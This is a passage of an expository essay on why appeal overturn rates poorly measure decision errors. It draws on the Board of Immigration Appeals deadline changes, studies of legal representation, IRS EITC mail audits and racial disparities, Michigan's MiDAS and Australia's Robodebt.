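The United States is about to introduce a much stricter barrier. When an immigration judge orders someone's removal from the country, that person can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The judges and the Board both belong to the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department. In February 2026, EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) announced three main changes:

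- The deadline for most appeals would fall from 30 days to 10. Most asylum cases would keep the 30 days, because a statute sets that deadline.
- The Board would dismiss every appeal without considering its merits unless a majority of its permanent members voted within 10 days to hear it.
- People would lose any argument that they left out of their notice of appeal.

EOIR's main reason was the backlog, which had grown from 37,285 appeals in 2015 to 202,946 in 2025. It also argued, plausibly, that delay attracts weak appeals. A removal order normally doesn't become final while an appeal is pending, so someone with a hopeless case can still gain years in the country by filing. In the benefit examples, by contrast, a rightly refused person gained nothing from a failed appeal.

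EOIR's evidence that the appeals were weak is much poorer. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the Board sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about 0.2%. That count excludes remands, in which the Board sends a case back to the immigration judge. Some remands are for routine reasons, such as updating a background check, but others are ordered because the first decision was faulty. The 0.2% is therefore too low even as an overturn rate, and correcting it would require a breakdown of the remands. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*, fourteen former members of the Board called the department's statistics "misleading, or perhaps entirely false".

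The 10-day deadline filters out people who can't act quickly. The notice must reach the Board by the deadline, so mailing it on the tenth day is too late. EOIR argued that people no longer needed 30 days because they could file electronically, and that the new limit would treat both sides equally because it also covers appeals by the government. But the government always has lawyers. In 2024, only 33% of people in removal proceedings had one, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026).

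EOIR acknowledged that some people would find it harder to get a lawyer in time. It replied that they could file without one, and that someone whose appeal the Board dismissed would have up to 55 days to find a lawyer for a federal court case. But a lawyer hired on day 40 can't add arguments to the notice of appeal. AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, warned that people who had gone through their hearing alone might not be able to identify the legal errors in the decision. They may file on time but leave out an argument that would have won.

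An appeal also costs $1,030 under EOIR's June 2026 fee rule. That total includes the older $110 fee and a charge added by a July 2025 law. The government pays nothing to appeal. People who can't afford the fee can ask the Board to waive it, but a person in detention would have had to find both the money and a lawyer within ten days (Sury, 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*).

In its February rule, EOIR said the higher fee had not noticeably affected the number of appeals, which would suggest that it had not filtered out many weak ones. But this was only early experience, and if judges were ordering more removals, a steady number of appeals would mean that a smaller share of people were appealing. The types of people who appealed could also have changed while the total stayed the same.

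### The ruling and the position now

Judge Randolph Moss of the US District Court for the District of Columbia struck down all three changes on 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect. He did so mainly because EOIR had adopted them without first giving the public notice and a chance to comment. He left in place some smaller changes, including a requirement that both sides file their written arguments at the same time. Because his objection was mainly procedural, EOIR could adopt the same rules again after taking comments.

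It has now done that through a final rule published on 17 November, which restores all three changes from 17 December 2026, according to Lerner (2026) in *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*. Until then, the deadline remains 30 days. On 23 November, the Board decided that it has no power to accept a late appeal, however good the reason, overruling an earlier decision that had allowed an exception. Navarro (2026), in *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days*, reports that the Justice Department had invoked that exception six days earlier.

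Once the rule takes effect, the success-rate test will hardly work. The Board will decide most appeals without considering their merits, so a dismissal will be weak evidence that the immigration judge was right. Board members will choose which cases to hear, and EOIR wants them to choose cases that raise new legal questions. A plain factual mistake about one person's life may be a strong ground for appeal but raise no new legal question.

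Federal courts could still catch some of these errors. EOIR predicted no significant increase in federal court cases, partly because people who would have won before the Board would have no reason to go to court. But under the new rule, the Board may dismiss their appeals, leaving them with a final removal order and a good reason to challenge it. They would have 30 days to file in a federal court of appeals, and many would have to do so without a lawyer.

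## Do people with lawyers win because of the help or because of their cases?

Many immigrants who face the new ten-day deadline will have no lawyer. People with lawyers win far more often than people without, in immigration courts and in many tribunals. If this is because lawyers help, some people without them are losing cases they should win, and the overturn rate counts those losses as correct decisions. If lawyers just choose cases that would have won anyway, the rate is a better guide to errors. All the studies below concern decisions made by people, not software.

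### How big is the gap?

*A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (Eagly and Shafer, 2015) analysed 1.2 million US deportation cases that judges decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37% of the immigrants had a lawyer, and 14% of those in detention did. The study counted a case as a success if the judge ended it or granted relief from deportation, such as asylum. In detention, 21% of people with lawyers succeeded, compared with 2% of people without. Among people the government never detained, the gap was 43 percentage points.

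Much of the gap opened before a judge considered anyone's reasons for staying. People have to apply for relief, and 97% of detained immigrants without a lawyer never did. After adjusting for detention, region of origin, type of charge, court and year, Eagly and Shafer found that with a lawyer, the odds of applying were 15 times as high, the odds that a judge granted an application were 5.5 times as high, and the odds that a judge ended the case were 1.8 times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying them by 5.5 would raise a 20% chance to 58%. None of the adjustments directly measures the strength of a person's claim, and Eagly and Shafer say they don't argue that lawyers caused the difference.

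*Access to Counsel in Immigration Court, Revisited* (Eagly, Shafer and Moulton, 2025) reports that more immigrants had a lawyer in the years that followed, including 52% of people whose cases finished between 2013 and 2024. Of those with a lawyer, 64% succeeded, compared with 14% of those without. But about 180,000 of the people who succeeded without a lawyer had their cases end early, often because the government chose not to pursue them, and only about 14,000 won relief.

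Among people whose cases were still pending in 2024, 31% had a lawyer and almost 2.9 million did not. The federal court cited a similar figure, 33%, when it struck down the ten-day deadline. Some of those without a lawyer may find one later, but the share with a lawyer was 47% in 2012, so the supply of lawyers has not kept up with the backlog.

These figures cover hearings before immigration judges, and the share of people with lawyers on appeal could be higher or lower. Someone who lost alone may look for a lawyer before appealing, or may give up. The Justice Department has also made representation harder to track by dropping it from its annual statistics after the 2016 edition and later replacing those reports with one-page sheets.

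The best-known British study is *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals*, which Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn wrote for the government in 1989. It covered four tribunals, for social security, employment, immigration and mental health, according to Mullen's *Representation at Tribunals* (1990). Genn and Genn drew on case files, interviews and observation, and used a regression to separate the effect of a representative from other influences. They found that specialist representatives, who were not always lawyers, raised the chance of success independently of those influences. In mental health tribunals, the chance rose from 20% to 35%, according to Hansard (1993), the record of the UK Parliament.

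Mullen called the general conclusion "virtually unassailable". That seems too strong, because a regression can control only for what the researchers recorded. In *Litigants in person*, a review for the Ministry of Justice, Williams (2011) found that most studies reached similar conclusions but few fully controlled for case complexity.

### How selection can create or hide a gap

Suppose a lawyer adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of winning. Strong cases win 70% of the time without a lawyer and 80% with one, while weak cases win 10% of the time without a lawyer and 20% with one. The gap in win rates between people with and without lawyers then depends on which cases get lawyers.

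| Who gets a lawyer | Strong cases among people with lawyers | Strong cases among people without | Success with a lawyer | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly people with strong cases | 80% | 30% | 68% | 28% |
| People chosen at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Mostly people with weak cases | 30% | 80% | 38% | 58% |

In the first row, the gap is four times the real benefit. In the last, lawyers appear to do harm.

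Lawyers have good reasons to prefer strong cases. In US disability claims, representatives normally receive a quarter of the claimant's back pay, up to $6,000, and nothing if the claim fails. Free legal services may also want to use their limited time where it will bring results. But Eagly and colleagues cite interviews with immigration lawyers in which 19 said they took hard cases and seven said they took only strong ones.

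Clients select themselves too. Finding a free lawyer can take many phone calls, and someone persistent enough to make them may also be good at tracking down documents and witnesses.

In British social security appeals in 1986, the apparent benefit of representation depended heavily on the comparison used. Claimants won 47.8% of appeals when a representative attended and 18.9% when none did, a gap of 29 points (Hansard, 1987). But in more than half of the hearings without a representative, the claimant didn't attend either. Claimants who attended alone won 32% of the time, and the figures imply that only about 9% won when nobody attended. Comparing represented claimants only with those who attended alone reduces the gap to 16 points. It isn't clear that this is the fairer comparison, though, because it leaves out part of the representative's help if the representative persuaded the claimant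 to attend.

We also can't assume that selection explains most gaps of this kind. In appeals over Disability Living Allowance, the benefit that PIP began to replace in 2013, claimants won 46% of oral hearings and 18% of cases decided on paper. People with stronger cases may have been more likely to ask for a hearing. Thomas and Genn (2013) tested this explanation in *Understanding tribunal decision-making* by giving the same real appeal, about a 10-year-old boy with ADHD, to 66 tribunal panels. Among panels that read only the original papers, 24% allowed the appeal, compared with 60% of those that also watched a film of the hearing. This gap was wider than the one in real cases, even though every panel judged the same case.

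A third set of panels read the papers with the new facts from the hearing added, such as how the boy behaved at school and at night. Half of these panels allowed the appeal, so most of the benefit of a hearing seems to have come from the extra information. An adviser could have put the same facts in the file, though the experiment didn't test the effect of lawyers. Thomas and Genn deliberately chose a finely balanced case, so the effect would probably be smaller in clearer ones.

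### A lottery for legal help

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) chose at random who would be offered help, so people with stronger cases were no more likely to get an offer. They worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office that represented people in disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Either a claimant who was refused benefits or a former employer who objects to an award can appeal, and a judge then hears the evidence afresh.

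Between 2008 and 2010, 207 claimants who had phoned the bureau for help agreed to take part. The bureau offered to represent 78 of them and gave the other 129 the names of other services. Of those offered representation, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others. With statistical modelling, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. Without modelling, the upper end is a gain of 16. Among claimants challenging a refusal, 70% won with an offer and 65% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

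The offer did slow cases down, from an average of 37 days to 53, probably because the students needed time to prepare. Greiner and Pattanayak estimate that about a third of the bureau's clients had been wrongly refused and would eventually win, so many of them probably waited longer for their money.

The trial tested the effect of offering help. More than 90% of the people who received an offer had a representative, but about 39% of those without an offer found one elsewhere, so the offer raised representation by only about 51 percentage points. If the offer affected results only by giving more people a representative, a 5-point gain from the offer would mean a gain of roughly 10 points from having a representative. The top of the narrower interval would mean a gain of about 18 points from having a representative.

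Greiner and Pattanayak reply that a large effect would still have shown up, since the same comparison revealed the delay. But a trial big enough to detect a 40% increase in waiting time can still miss a moderate rise in wins. When they estimated the effect of having a representative, the interval ran from a 14-point drop to a 23-point rise, which they said was too wide to be useful.

Greiner and Pattanayak couldn't just compare people with and without representatives, because they suspected that people who found one after the bureau turned them down were unusually determined "Go-Getters". Bob Sable objected that some of these people had made no special effort. Harvard students had passed their names to another legal service, which then phoned them. Greiner and Pattanayak answered that the students may have referred the most sympathetic claimants, who might have won anyway. Nobody recorded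 how the students chose, so neither account can be checked.

Even without an offer of help, people won 65% of their appeals against refusals, while claimants across Massachusetts won 47%. The bureau may have been reaching the people who needed it least, since clients had to phone and ask for help. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary of the trial, divides potential clients into those who would win anyway, those who would lose anyway and those for whom help changes the result. A service that waits for people to call may reach too few in the last group. Greiner and Pattanayak also suggest that the issues may have been simple, or that the judges, who questioned witnesses themselves, may have done much of what a lawyer would do.

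Experiments in housing courts have found much larger effects. Williams describes one in New York, by Seron and colleagues, in which giving low-income tenants a lawyer made a big difference regardless of the merits of their cases. Eagly and Shafer cite one in Massachusetts in which people facing eviction did far better if a legal aid office offered to help them. The value of a lawyer therefore depends a lot on the type of case, and probably on how much the judge helps people without one.

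### Help with the first application

A lawyer can also prevent an appeal by helping with the original claim. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand studied this in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (2022), using US Social Security disability insurance claims filed between 2010 and 2014. The share of applicants with a representative at the first decision, which an examiner makes without a hearing, rose from 8% to 15% over those years.

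Directly comparing applicants with and without representatives would have been misleading. Representatives chose promising clients. The applicants who sought help also differed from those who didn't: people with back problems, who are less likely to be approved, used representatives more than average, while people with terminal illnesses used them less. Hoynes and colleagues therefore needed something that affected who got help but was unrelated to the applicant's case. They used the share of local appeal hearings that disability law firms had handled in the month before each person applied. Firms also took on more new claims in places where they were already busy with hearings.

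Suppose a strong presence of firms raises early representation by 10 percentage points and first-stage awards by 2.3 points. If the firms affect awards only by representing people, those 2.3 extra awards per 100 applicants must have gone to the 10 who got a representative because of where and when they applied. Representation therefore raised their chance of an award by 23 points. This method, called instrumental variables, would fail if firms gathered in places where examiners were becoming more generous for other reasons. Hoynes and colleagues give evidence against such problems, but no test can rule them all out.

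The actual estimate was also 23 points, compared with an average award rate of 32%. Early representation cut the chance of an appeal by 60 points and the total time a claim took by 316 days, but the share of people who eventually received benefits did not detectably change. These figures apply only to applicants who would have a representative where firms are common but not where they are rare.

Nearly all the extra awards went to people whose conditions were on an official list that qualifies them automatically. The benefit was greatest for people with mental impairments and small for people with back pain, which rarely meets the list's criteria. Representatives probably helped by putting the right medical evidence in the file before the examiner read it.

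The following example uses the estimated changes of 23 and 60, but the other numbers are invented. Of 100 applicants, 57 qualify, and everyone who is wrongly refused then appeals and wins.

| | Without early help | With early help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awards at the first decision | 30 | 53 |
| Wrong refusals | 27 | 4 |
| Right refusals | 43 | 43 |
| Appeals | 65 | 5 |
| Successful appeals | 27 | 4 |
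| Final awards | 57 | 57 |
| Error rate among refusals | 39% | 9% |
| Overturn rate | 42% | 80% |

Early help removes most of the errors, yet the overturn rate almost doubles because hopeless appeals fall even faster than good ones. An agency that judged its examiners by that rate would wrongly conclude that they had become much worse. The drop in the number of appeals does reflect better decisions here, but a fee would also reduce appeals. To tell whether decisions have improved or claimants have been discouraged, the agency has to follow people from their first application and see whether as many of them end up with benefits.

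Even that check is imperfect. Some wrongly refused people may have given up because their representative saw little profit in continuing, while others received benefits they would not have pursued alone. These effects could cancel out in the total.

By the time of a hearing, 82% of claimants had a representative. The study therefore largely compares early help with later help, and the unchanged total doesn't mean that representatives make no difference to who gets benefits. The Harvard trial instead tested help that arrived after the first decision, too late to prevent an appeal.

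### Lawyers who take every case

Eagly and Shafer called for a trial that would assign lawyers to immigrants at random. Another way to reduce selection is to represent everyone. Since 2013, the New York Immigrant Family Unity Project has provided free lawyers to detained immigrants without first judging the merits of their cases. Eagly and colleagues cite an evaluation that found the project increased representation and improved results. To separate the effect of having a lawyer from the effect of selection, researchers would need to compare results for everyone at the court before and after the programme began, including people who would never have found a lawyer themselves. They would also need to compare them with results at a similar court without the programme, because immigration policy changes often and could affect results too.

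National figures provide a weaker test. Between the two periods that Eagly and colleagues studied, the share of detained immigrants with a lawyer rose from 14% to 31%. If lawyers had been winning mainly by picking the best cases, their success rate should have dropped as they took on many more. It hardly changed, from 21% to 19%.

However, the later figure counts dismissals, which were rare before, so it could miss a decline. Among detained people who applied for relief, the share who won it fell from 48% to 34% with a lawyer and from 21% to 15% without. Both rates fell by about 30%, so stricter judges or rules seem a more likely cause than lawyers accepting weaker cases. This is some evidence that lawyers do more than choose strong cases, but it can't show how much of the gap they cause.

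### What an overturn rate measures when help is uneven

Genn and Genn concluded that representation makes tribunal decisions more accurate. In 1993, the Lord Chancellor told Parliament that their methods and general conclusions were considered reliable, but that his department had found no significant evidence of inaccurate decisions. It is hard to accept both statements, because if a case would end differently with a representative than without one, at least one of those results is wrong, unless the rules allow either. But a higher success rate alone doesn't show whether the additional wins are correct.

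Differences in legal representation also make it harder to compare cities' overturn rates. Suppose half of all appealed refusals are wrong in each of two cities. Reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong ones when the person has a lawyer and 40% when they don't, and they overturn 10% of the right ones either way. If 80% of appellants have a lawyer in the first city and 20% in the second, the overturn rates are 41% and 29%. The first city looks worse, although the same share of appealed refusals is wrong in both. If the first city then closed its legal aid office and representation fell to 20%, its overturn rate would drop to 29% without any improvement in its decisions.

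Publishing separate success rates for people with and without lawyers would help a little. In UK social security tribunals in 2012/13, appellants with representatives won 63% of the time, compared with 47% of all appellants, according to JUSTICE. But as the example of strong and weak cases showed, a difference in success rates can reflect both the help people received and which cases got representation.

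A tribunal with too few free lawyers could learn more about their effect by allocating them by lottery. Suppose 40 of every 100 appellants win without a lawyer and 55 of every 100 win with one. Experts could then recheck a random sample of wins from each group, using all the evidence either side could obtain. If every win in both groups proved correct, the 15 extra wins with lawyers would be real corrections. At least 15 of the 60 people who lost without a lawyer would then have been wrongly refused, though the tribunal's records would list all 60 refusals as checked and upheld.

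## What happens when silence is counted as agreement?

Many adverse decisions become final without a hearing. Software flags somebody, the agency sends a letter asking for proof, and if no reply arrives in time, the agency refuses the claim or records a debt. This is a default, an outcome that takes effect because the person didn't reply.

Agencies need some rule that counts silence as agreement, because otherwise anyone could keep a benefit by ignoring letters. But silence is poor evidence that the software was right, because the agency's file doesn't show why someone didn't reply. Some people stay silent because they know they weren't entitled to the money. Others don't understand the letter, never receive it, or can't find documents to prove, for example, that a nephew lived with them.

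### Audits by mail

The best evidence on defaults comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US government payment to low-income workers that is largest for parents. Workers claim it by reporting their own eligibility on their tax returns. A child must usually be a relative who lived with the claimant for more than half the year, which can be hard to prove when parents live apart.

*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) cites official estimates that 43–50% of EITC claimants claimed too much, and that 23–32% of the money was claimed in error. The two estimates cover different years, but the gap between them suggests that many claims were only partly wrong.

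The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs software checks on every return that claims a child for the credit. Returns that appear to break certain rules get a risk score, which the IRS uses to help choose whom to audit. It writes to those taxpayers and gives them 30 days to send proof, such as a birth certificate or school records. It usually holds the refund in the meantime.

If the taxpayer does not reply, the IRS sends further notices. After about six months of silence, it refuses the whole credit, even if only part of the claim was in doubt. The taxpayer then has 90 days to appeal to the US Tax Court, an independent body. To claim the credit again in later years, the taxpayer must file an extra form.

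Mail audits are much cheaper than face-to-face audits. But *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally make people report their taxes more accurately afterwards, while mail audits sometimes make them report less accurately.

### Most audits end without a reply

Guyton and colleagues examined about 510,000 mail audits of returns that the IRS had flagged between 2008 and 2015. The credit at stake averaged about $4,200 for self-employed people (29% of their average reported income) and $3,500 for wage earners (21%).

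| Result of the audit | Self-employed | Wage earners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter undelivered, credit refused | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| No reply, credit refused | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Replied, credit refused, signed to accept | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Replied, credit refused, did not sign | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Credit allowed in full or in part | 8.1% | 9.5% |

More than half of the audits ended in a default. The unsigned refusals are hard to interpret too, because people faced no penalty for not signing and may have given up partway through.

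If we assume that everyone who signed had made an invalid claim and that every claim the IRS allowed was valid, we can classify about a quarter of wage earners' claims as valid or invalid. The rest could be either, so the share of all their claims that were valid could be anywhere from about 10% to 84%.

In the settled cases, 37% of claims were valid. If the same were true of people who never replied, more than a third of the defaults would have taken money from someone entitled to it. The real share may well be lower, because people with good documents have the most reason to reply.

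A 2004 study by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, looked at people who asked the IRS to reconsider an audit that had refused them the credit. Of these people, 43% received more money. Those who did ended up with an average of 96% of what they had first claimed, so the original refusals in their cases were almost completely wrong.

That 43% is an overturn rate, so it can't be applied to people who never came back. The Advocate's 2007 research has a similar limit. It found that people with a representative were nearly twice as likely to keep the credit, but representatives may have chosen the better cases, as in immigration courts. The Advocate's surveys are more useful for explaining why people don't respond. According to Guyton and colleagues, the Advocate's reports indicate that many people under audit may not know they are being audited or may not understand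 which documents to send.

### What people did afterwards

Guyton and colleagues also followed people for several years. The IRS gives many returns similar risk scores but audits only some of them, partly because of chance factors such as how many returns arrive at different points in the season. The researchers could therefore compare audited people with similar people whom the IRS had flagged but not audited.

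A year later, about 65% of the unaudited group claimed the credit, and the rate in the audited group was about 30 percentage points lower. Audited people also became less likely to file a tax return, by 22 percentage points among the self-employed and 15 among wage earners. Over seven years, audited self-employed people received an average of about $5,200 less in refunds, and audited wage earners about $7,000 less.

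Some of this probably reflects corrected errors. The chance that a different taxpayer claimed the same child rose by 7–8 percentage points, perhaps because the right person was now claiming or because families moved the claim to a relative with better paperwork. But the chance that anyone claimed the child fell by 10–13 points, so some families may have given up money they were owed.

Losing a refund seems to stop many people from claiming again, whether or not they were entitled to it, so a later drop in claiming isn't good evidence that the original claim was wrong. Claiming fell by 31–35 points among people who hadn't replied, similar to the drop of 33–40 points among those who had signed to accept the refusal. But it also fell by 28–31 points among people whose letters were never delivered, who can't have been reacting to them.

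Even people who proved their claims became 7–9 percentage points less likely to claim the next year, but this sign that audits discourage valid claims doesn't hold up well in a larger set of about 1.3 million audits. In that set, the drop was only 2 points among the self-employed, and wage earners who had proved their claims became 5 points more likely to claim.

### Who gets the letters?

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood:

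P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Repeating the calculation for non-Black people and scaling the two results to add up to 1 gives the probability. The method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts someone with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated chance of being Black. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to that estimated chance. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated chance face more audits for other reasons, such as lower incomes.

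Both conditions held among 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers matched to North Carolina voter records, which list race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, which are that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Most of the gap was among people who claimed the EITC. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits, according to Fortune (2024). The software didn't use race. About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came from a program called the Dependent Database, which selects returns without anyone reviewing its choices.

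### Why the prediction target mattered

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax, so differences in underpayment don't fully explain why Black claimants faced more audits. Ordinary audit records can't show this because the IRS finds out what people really owed only if it audits them, a problem called selective labels. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, in which examiners check almost every line of the return.

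They then trained two models on the random audits of EITC claimants. One predicted all unpaid tax, and the other only how much people had overclaimed in the EITC and two similar credits. They used each model to select 1.45% of returns, the share of EITC returns that the IRS audited. They also calculated whom the IRS would audit if it knew the true amounts in advance.

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
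| --- | --- | --- |
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the EITC, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Mistakes about children, which lead to large overclaims, were more common among Black claimants (27%, compared with 16% of others). Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute, because the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child.

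The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so these models are only stand-ins. But public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits, and the model with that target produced almost the same racial gap as the real system.

The target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who was overclaiming credits, the gap would have been 1.1 points instead of 2.0. Poor data may account for some of the rest. The birth records the IRS uses lacked the father's details for 54% of the children Black taxpayers claimed, compared with 37% for others. An eligible father missing from those records is harder for the software to recognise, so he may have to prove his claim by post.

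Focusing on credits also keeps audits cheap. The IRS spent about $23 on average to audit an EITC return without substantial business income and $370 to audit one with it. A model built to detect all unpaid tax would find more money, but each audit would take more work.

### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparities in May 2023. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division handling most EITC audits started 86,521 of them that year, down from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

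The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned trials of two machine-learning models. One is meant to identify people who don't qualify for credits and could replace the current rules. The other is meant to identify false business expenses, in response to the finding about unpaid tax. The IRS expected early results from the business-expense trial in June 2025, and results from the credit trial about a year after it began in fiscal 2025.

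The IRS has also filled in many missing details about parents with help from the Social Security Administration, though the records are still less complete for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no goal for reducing the racial gap, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

Fewer EITC audits should mean fewer defaults on the credit, but none of the changes TIGTA describes alters what happens when someone doesn't reply. People who do reply may find it harder to get help. Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* reports that Taxpayer Services, the division that runs most of these audits, shrank from 42,122 to 33,264 employees during 2025.

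### Could a model learn to choose people who don't answer?

According to TIGTA, the IRS judges audits by the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the share of audits that leave a return unchanged. Defaults almost certainly improve the last figure by lowering it. In the years that Guyton and colleagues cover, only 7–11% of mail audits of EITC returns ended with no change, so the IRS must have counted most defaults as changes. Elzayn and colleagues point out that defaults are also the cheapest audits.

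Suppose an agency audits 100 people in each of two groups. People are equally likely to reply whether or not their claims are valid, and examiners judge every reply correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid claims | 40 | 20 |
| People who reply | 80 | 30 |
| Claims refused after a reply | 32 | 6 |
| Claims refused by default | 20 | 70 |
| All refusals | 52 | 76 |
| Valid claims refused | 12 | 56 |

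Group B has half as many invalid claims as group A but many more refusals. If the agency trains a model to predict refusals, the model will tend to select people like those in group B. If the agency then audits 200 people from that group, its apparent success rate rises from 64% to 76%, but the agency stops only 40 invalid claims instead of 60 and refuses 112 valid claims instead of 68. The new results then go into the training data and make the model look even better. Recording defaults separately from confirmed errors would remove the most obvious cause of this problem.

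This is an inference about what could happen. Elzayn and colleagues, Guyton and colleagues, and TIGTA do not show that an IRS model has learned to select people who don't reply.

Guyton and colleagues found that information on tax returns helps predict who will reply. For example, wage earners who had filed a return or claimed the credit the year before were slightly less likely to stay silent. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so a model that learned from defaults could widen the racial gap.

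Some evidence also suggests that the IRS's selection system is not much more likely to select people who don't reply. If it were, defaults should be more common among returns with a higher chance of selection, but Guyton and colleagues found that audit results hardly varied with that chance. However, their main sample left out the returns with the highest risk scores, which the IRS almost always audits.

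### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated silence as evidence of fraud. In October 2013, it introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with employers' records. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they were back at work.

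If a claimant didn't reply to the questionnaire, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but someone who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the decision too.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones, under pressure from a federal lawsuit. It first reviewed about 22,000 automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review concluded that 85% of about 40,000 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an official had played some part.

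Unlike an overturn rate, these figures include people who never appealed. But they measure errors only in findings of fraud, and some of the people the agency cleared may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The difference between 85% and 44% also doesn't show how many errors the officials prevented, because the officials may have handled different kinds of cases.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

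Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, calculated welfare debts from incomplete income data. Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data often showed only their annual income. The scheme's software divided that income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work, and calculate that she had been overpaid. She had to correct this herself, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the debt stood. Before the scheme, officials had often obtained such records directly from employers.

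In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement with people who had sued the government over the scheme. The judge, Bernard Murphy, said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nearly nine in ten therefore paid something. An official who treated payment as acceptance of the debt would have concluded that the scheme was working well.

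Some people did challenge their debts. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, and they didn't bind officials in other cases. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, but it accepted the losses and kept using averages for everyone else.

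*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI, lists strategic concessions and delay among the ways institutions resist being held to account. Robodebt fits that description. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until a second woman's case, in November 2019. The following year, it agreed to refund people without waiting for them to apply.

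A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful unless the law changed. The government therefore had reason to doubt the method before it sent the first letter, and it could have found the error without many appeals.

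## Who appeals when a platform removes a post or an account?

Online platforms also treat silence as agreement, on a far larger scale. YouTube's automated copyright system processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed about one in 200, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The rest stood unless the claimant dropped them or the uploader edited the video.

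On most large platforms, software checks new posts against known material or scores them for signs of rule-breaking. It then removes a post or passes it to a moderator, who also reviews posts that users report. A user whose post is removed should get a notice and can usually ask the platform to reconsider. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest platforms to explain their decisions and to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They can't decide complaints using software alone. A user who still disagrees can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified.

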